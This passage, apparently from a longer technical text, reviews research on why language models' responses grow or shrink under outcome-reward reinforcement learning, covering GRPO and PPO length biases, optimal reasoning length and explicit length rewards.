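As training with outcome reward proceeds, responses become longer in some published runs and shorter in others, whereas a general bias toward efficient reasoning should make them shorter. For most of these runs, the reported length is a token count, which is only a rough guide to the number of steps.

### Growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

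In the best-known case of growth, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses lengthened throughout training while its accuracy rose. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the growth to useful extra work, as the model learned to check its results, reconsider earlier steps and try other approaches within a single response. At one point in training, the model suddenly began to write "wait" much more often when going back over its reasoning.

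A change in the training set-up partly supports this explanation. At step 8,200 of 10,400, DeepSeek-AI doubled the limit on response length, and both length and accuracy jumped. Some problems apparently needed more tokens than the old limit allowed. But the jump doesn't show that all the added tokens were useful.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) question the explanation. They gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from, and it already reconsidered its steps in a fair number of responses. R1-Zero did so more often, but this did not necessarily come with higher accuracy. They mainly argue that the training algorithm itself may have lengthened the responses, whether or not the extra reasoning helped.

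### How GRPO weights long and short answers

For each question $q$, GRPO samples responses $o_1,\dots,o_G$ and gives each an advantage $A_i$, which is positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones. Liu and colleagues analyze this form of the objective:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_i\Big)\right],\qquad \rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}.$$

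$|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated it, and clipping limits how far one batch of responses can move that probability. When an update begins, all ratios equal 1, so each token of response $i$ has weight $A_i/|o_i|$ in the gradient, apart from the common factor $1/G$.

In the earlier group of 16 responses with 12 right answers, each wrong answer has an advantage of $-1.73$. If one wrong answer has 100 tokens and another has 1,000, the weight per token is $-0.0173$ in the short one and $-0.00173$ in the long one. At the token where the two responses diverge, the update therefore pushes against the short continuation ten times as hard. Over time, the wrong answers that remain will tend to be long. Right answers will tend to be short, because with an advantage of $+0.58$, each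 token gets $+0.0058$ in a right answer of 100 tokens and only $+0.00058$ in one of 1,000. Without the division, a token's weight would not depend on the length of its response.

In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) object that dividing by length need not weaken a longer response's total effect, because a longer response also has more terms in the sum. This is correct for the response as a whole, but the choice between a short and a long continuation happens at a single token, where dividing by length does make a difference.

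If an answer's chance of being right doesn't depend on its length, positive and negative advantages balance at every length, so the two effects cancel on average. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise finds that the bias is not very significant in GRPO, because right and wrong responses contribute about equally to each update. It finds a stronger bias in GSPO, a variant that computes one probability ratio for the whole response.

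Liu and colleagues tested the effect by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics questions with an outcome reward. They compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO, a version that drops the division by length and by the standard deviation of the rewards. Responses became longer under both methods as the reward rose. After the reward began to level off, responses kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On the test benchmarks, wrong answers were much shorter with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO.

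Dividing by length can explain only some of the growth in this experiment, since responses also grew without it. The experiment also changes two parts of the algorithm at once. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) offers further evidence that wrong answers are involved. With a simpler training method, models trained on both right and wrong responses wrote longer outputs than models trained only on right ones.

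It is less clear whether this bias affected DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Unlike the original GRPO formula, the objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* uses the probability of the whole response and does not divide by length. If the training code followed the printed version, the growth in response length must have had another cause. Liu and colleagues found the division in five open-source implementations of PPO, an older policy gradient method whose formula does not include it, so runs that don't use GRPO can have the same bias. *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide to reinforcement learning, still recommended Dr. GRPO in November 2026 for cases where responses lengthen without becoming more accurate.

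### When no answer is right

Some changes in response length cannot come from the reward. Fatemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Every response received the same reward, so the reward did not favor any length. Responses still grew longer under PPO and shrank to fewer than 80 tokens under GRPO.

When every advantage is zero under GRPO, only the penalty for moving away from the initial model remains. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that shorter responses incur a smaller penalty, which would explain the collapse. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that PPO may also discourage long responses, because it usually applies this penalty at every token.

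For the growth under PPO, Fatemi and colleagues point to the way it spreads the final reward over earlier tokens. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward from each point in a response, and a setting $\lambda$ determines how far back a surprise at the end reaches. With $\lambda=0.95$, a common choice, a token 100 places before the end receives only 0.6% of the surprise. If $R$ is the difference between the final reward and the prediction just before it, and $T$ is the length, the average loss is approximately proportional to

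$$-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)},$$

apart from an error term that depends on the prediction network. A wrong answer has negative $R$ and therefore a positive loss, which is about ten times smaller for 1,000 tokens than for 100. For a right answer, the loss is lower if the response is short.

Fatemi and colleagues conclude from a theorem that PPO favors long responses when answers are wrong and short ones when they are right. But the theorem compares loss values, while training follows gradients, and an update cannot change the length of a response the model has already written. The theorem therefore makes the direction of the effect plausible but does not prove it.

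### A controlled case of shortening

In *When More is Less*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on programming problems. The model's responses became shorter on average as its accuracy rose. They then studied the effect in a task where the number of steps is known.

The task is a chain of additions, and the model can do one or more additions per step. For $1+2+3+4+5+6+7$, it could take six steps with one addition each or two steps with three each. Wu and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on worked solutions of different lengths in equal proportions. On problems with 24 additions, the model's accuracy depended on how many steps it took:

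| Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5 | 96% |
| 6 | 95% |
| 8 | 94% |
| 12 | 89% |
| 24 | 68% |

They then trained the model further using PPO with an outcome reward. Over 40 training steps, it increasingly chose the five-step solution.

This experiment meets two of the three conditions for a test of implicit bias. The same network could carry out several procedures, and training moved it to a short one that it had not favored at the start. The experiment does not meet the third condition, equal rewards, because the five-step solution was the most accurate as well as the shortest in the comparison. Any method that improves accuracy would have favored it.

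Wu and colleagues explain the differences in accuracy with a model of errors. A step succeeds if the model picks the right subproblem and solves it correctly. If the chance of a wrong choice is $\sigma$ and the chance of a wrong solution is $E$, the accuracy after $N$ steps is proportional to

$$\big((1-\sigma)(1-E)\big)^N .$$

Fewer steps leave fewer occasions for an error, but each step has to do more, which increases $E$. To illustrate this, let $\sigma$ be 1%, and let $E$ grow with the square of the number of additions per step. For a weaker model, $E$ is 0.1% with one addition, and for a stronger model it is 0.02%. With 24 additions in total, this gives:

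| Steps | Additions per step | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | 77% | 78% |
| 8 | 3 | 86% | 91% |
| 3 | 8 | 80% | 93% |
| 1 | 24 | 42% | 88% |

The weaker model does best with eight steps and the stronger one with three. But on the two chains, every forward step is equally hard and the steps in direct traversal are no larger, so the risk per step always favors the shorter walk.

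Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in existing language models. They sampled 60 solutions of varying length for each of 30 hard mathematics questions. Accuracy peaked at 14 steps for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and at 4 steps for one with 72 billion. The optimal number of steps was higher for harder questions. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) also predicts shorter optimal lengths for more capable models, using a different theory. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) confirms the effect of difficulty for several Qwen2.5 models.

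If training moves a model toward the length at which it is most accurate, responses can grow or shrink depending on their initial length. The 2025 paper calls this tendency a "simplicity bias". The abstract of the conference version, *When More Is Less* (2026), instead describes reinforcement learning as "calibrating" the length of the reasoning. "Calibrating" fits the evidence better, because the most accurate length is not necessarily the shortest.

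### Shortening in larger reasoning models

Outcome reward can also shorten the responses of models that already reason at length. In *Implicit Compression Regularization*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO on mathematics problems, without a reward for brevity. Fatemi and colleagues trained two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with PPO on eight mathematics problems, which the models could solve at least occasionally. The table gives averages over the benchmarks in each paper, so only the changes within a row are comparable.

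| Model | Training | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 9,250 | 5,998 | 68.9% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 8,809 | 5,689 | 68.4% | 69.5% |
| R1-distilled, 1.5B | PPO | 6,848 | 3,119 | 57.0% | 58.4% |
| R1-distilled, 7B | PPO | 5,249 | 3,149 | 71.6% | 72.1% |

For the two distilled models, the gain in average accuracy comes entirely from a set of multiple-choice questions on science and engineering. Accuracy fell by 1.2 to 3.2 percentage points on all three mathematics benchmarks. Fatemi and colleagues also chose which stage of training to report by looking for short responses with reasonable accuracy. These runs therefore show that the models could drop many tokens with little loss of accuracy, but they don't show that the models could do so without any loss.

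Neither set of runs isolates the effect of the reward, because both also favor short correct answers for other reasons. The PPO runs include the length effect described above, and the GRPO runs use the formula that divides by length. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B could already reason well before this training and got most of the test problems right, so short correct answers had many chances to influence the updates.

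Fatemi and colleagues also varied problem difficulty by training on three sets of four competition problems, which the initial model solved in 38%, 25% and 16% of attempts. On all three sets, responses became shorter as accuracy rose, under both PPO and GRPO. Together with the results on unsolvable problems, this suggests that a model must sometimes succeed before training shortens its responses. That would also fit the growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's response length, since the model began with a low success rate on hard problems. However, its responses kept getting longer after its accuracy had become high.

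Shorter responses do not always mean more efficient reasoning. *LORE* (2025) describes a model that judges how relevant a product is to a search. During reinforcement learning, its responses became shorter and then levelled off in length, while its performance improved. The task needs little reasoning, so the model probably dropped unnecessary text. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model trained with plain GRPO stopped writing out its reasoning, and its responses shrank almost to nothing. This was a shortcut rather than a more efficient version of the same procedure. A model that was also rewarded for its reasoning kept its response length and was more accurate.

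The form of the reward also affects response length. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that responses initially became shorter when the reward was the log-probability of the reference answer, but not when it was an ordinary reward for correctness.

### Correctness and length within the same question

Wrong answers are often longer than right ones, but hard questions could cause both the errors and the length. Comparing several responses to the same question controls for difficulty. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) made this comparison for several reasoning models. On mathematics benchmarks, choosing the shortest response instead of a random one raised average accuracy by 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Across all benchmarks tested, choosing the longest lowered average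 accuracy by 5.4 to 18.8 points. The comparison excluded responses that hit the token limit, so truncation does not explain the difference.

Wang, Deng and colleagues use this pattern as a training signal. They compute the correlation between correctness and length within each group of responses. If the correlation is negative on average, right answers tend to be shorter than the group's mean length. The shortest right answer cannot be longer than the average right answer, so it also tends to be shorter than the group's mean. For example, in a group with right answers of 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens and a wrong answer of 7,000, the mean is 4,000, the right answers average 3,000, and the shortest is 2,000.

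If length and correctness are negatively correlated within a group of answers, the shortest right answer must be below the group's mean length, but this can also happen without a negative correlation. Suppose a group has two right answers of 2,000 and 6,000 tokens and one wrong answer of 1,000. The right answers are longer on average, but the shorter one is still below the group's mean of 3,000. A short right answer is therefore weak evidence of whether a model generally writes too much.

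A constant risk of error per step, as in the two-chain task, would produce a negative correlation between response length and accuracy. But the correlation could also arise because errors make responses longer. A model that has gone wrong may detect a contradiction and keep trying, or get caught in repetition. In that case, cutting the response short would not prevent the error.

Length penalties also don't have the effect we would expect if the risk were constant. When Wang and colleagues rewarded short responses directly, the correlation moved toward zero and accuracy fell. If extra steps only added risk, accuracy should have risen as the model removed them. Some of the removed text must have been useful, or the penalty must have damaged the model's reasoning in another way.

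In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three models with different length penalties and, for comparison, without any. They sampled many responses to each problem and identified the most frequent answer. As responses grew longer, this answer was right on more problems, but individual responses differed from it more often. Accuracy therefore often peaked at an intermediate length.

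The disagreement would be expected if longer reasoning has more chances to go wrong. The improvement in the most frequent answer shows that the extra tokens also help. The two-chain model does not capture this benefit, because in it a detour never helps the walker find the right end.

These runs also show that outcome reward alone does not reliably lead a model to the response length at which it is most accurate. Without a length penalty, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged more than 12,000 tokens on AIME 2024 and got 19.5% of its answers right. The best run with a penalty used about 6,600 tokens and got 24.7% right. For Qwen3-1.7B, though, training without a penalty did as well as the best penalized run or slightly better. The runs for each model had the same number of training steps, so longer training might have changed these differences.

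### What explicit length rewards add

A reward for short responses makes efficiency part of the objective, so shorter responses under such a reward are not evidence of an implicit bias. They can still show how much shorter a model's responses could have been without the reward.

*SmartThinker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the best length for each question from the current group of responses, assuming that the lengths of all responses and of the correct ones each follow a normal distribution. For example, if all responses average 5,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 2,000, and the correct ones average 4,500 with a standard deviation of 1,500, the estimate is about 3,900 tokens. Only correct answers longer than the estimate lose part of their reward, and a cap on this loss keeps their advantage from becoming negative. Responses became up to 52.6% shorter while accuracy improved.

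The limit matters because GRPO compares each reward with the group's mean. Suppose a short right answer earns 1, a long right answer 0.67 and a wrong answer 0. In a group of eight with four short right answers, one long right answer and three wrong ones, the mean is 0.58, so training still favors the long right answer. With six short right answers, one long one and one wrong one, the mean is 0.83. The long answer now has a negative advantage, so training makes a valid derivation less likely. In *Think Twice*, an October 2026 report on two small language models, Vollmer (2026) proved that a length reward had this effect once more than two thirds of a group's answers were right, and also observed the effect in training.

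A simple length penalty can even make responses longer. In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) subtracted an amount proportional to the response's length from the reward. Qwen3-4B at first wrote shorter responses without losing accuracy. Later, the average response length rose again, mainly because wrong answers became longer. He and colleagues suspect that the pressure to be brief had damaged the model's ability to complete a valid solution.

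The popularity of length rewards suggests that outcome reward often leaves unnecessary text, but it is weak evidence by itself. Trainers may accept a loss of accuracy in exchange for shorter responses, and the excess length may come from the initial model instead of the reward. In the Qwen3-8B experiments of Wang, Deng and colleagues, one common length reward reduced the average response from 9,250 to 3,967 tokens, but accuracy fell from 68.9% to 64.4%, so some of the removed text was evidently useful.

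Their own method, which adds extra weight to the shortest right answers in each group without penalizing the others, gives stronger evidence. With it, Qwen3-8B averaged 5,133 tokens, 14% fewer than with plain GRPO, and its accuracy was 71.7% instead of 70.6%. Qwen3-4B used 17% fewer tokens, also with higher accuracy. In these two models, outcome reward alone removed a good deal of unnecessary length but left some that further training could remove.

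It is uncertain how far this result applies to the leading models of late 2026, because the larger of the two models compared, Qwen3-8B, has only about eight billion parameters. The comparison also counts tokens on problems whose shortest solution is unknown, so a 14% reduction could mean fewer reasoning steps or the same steps in fewer words.
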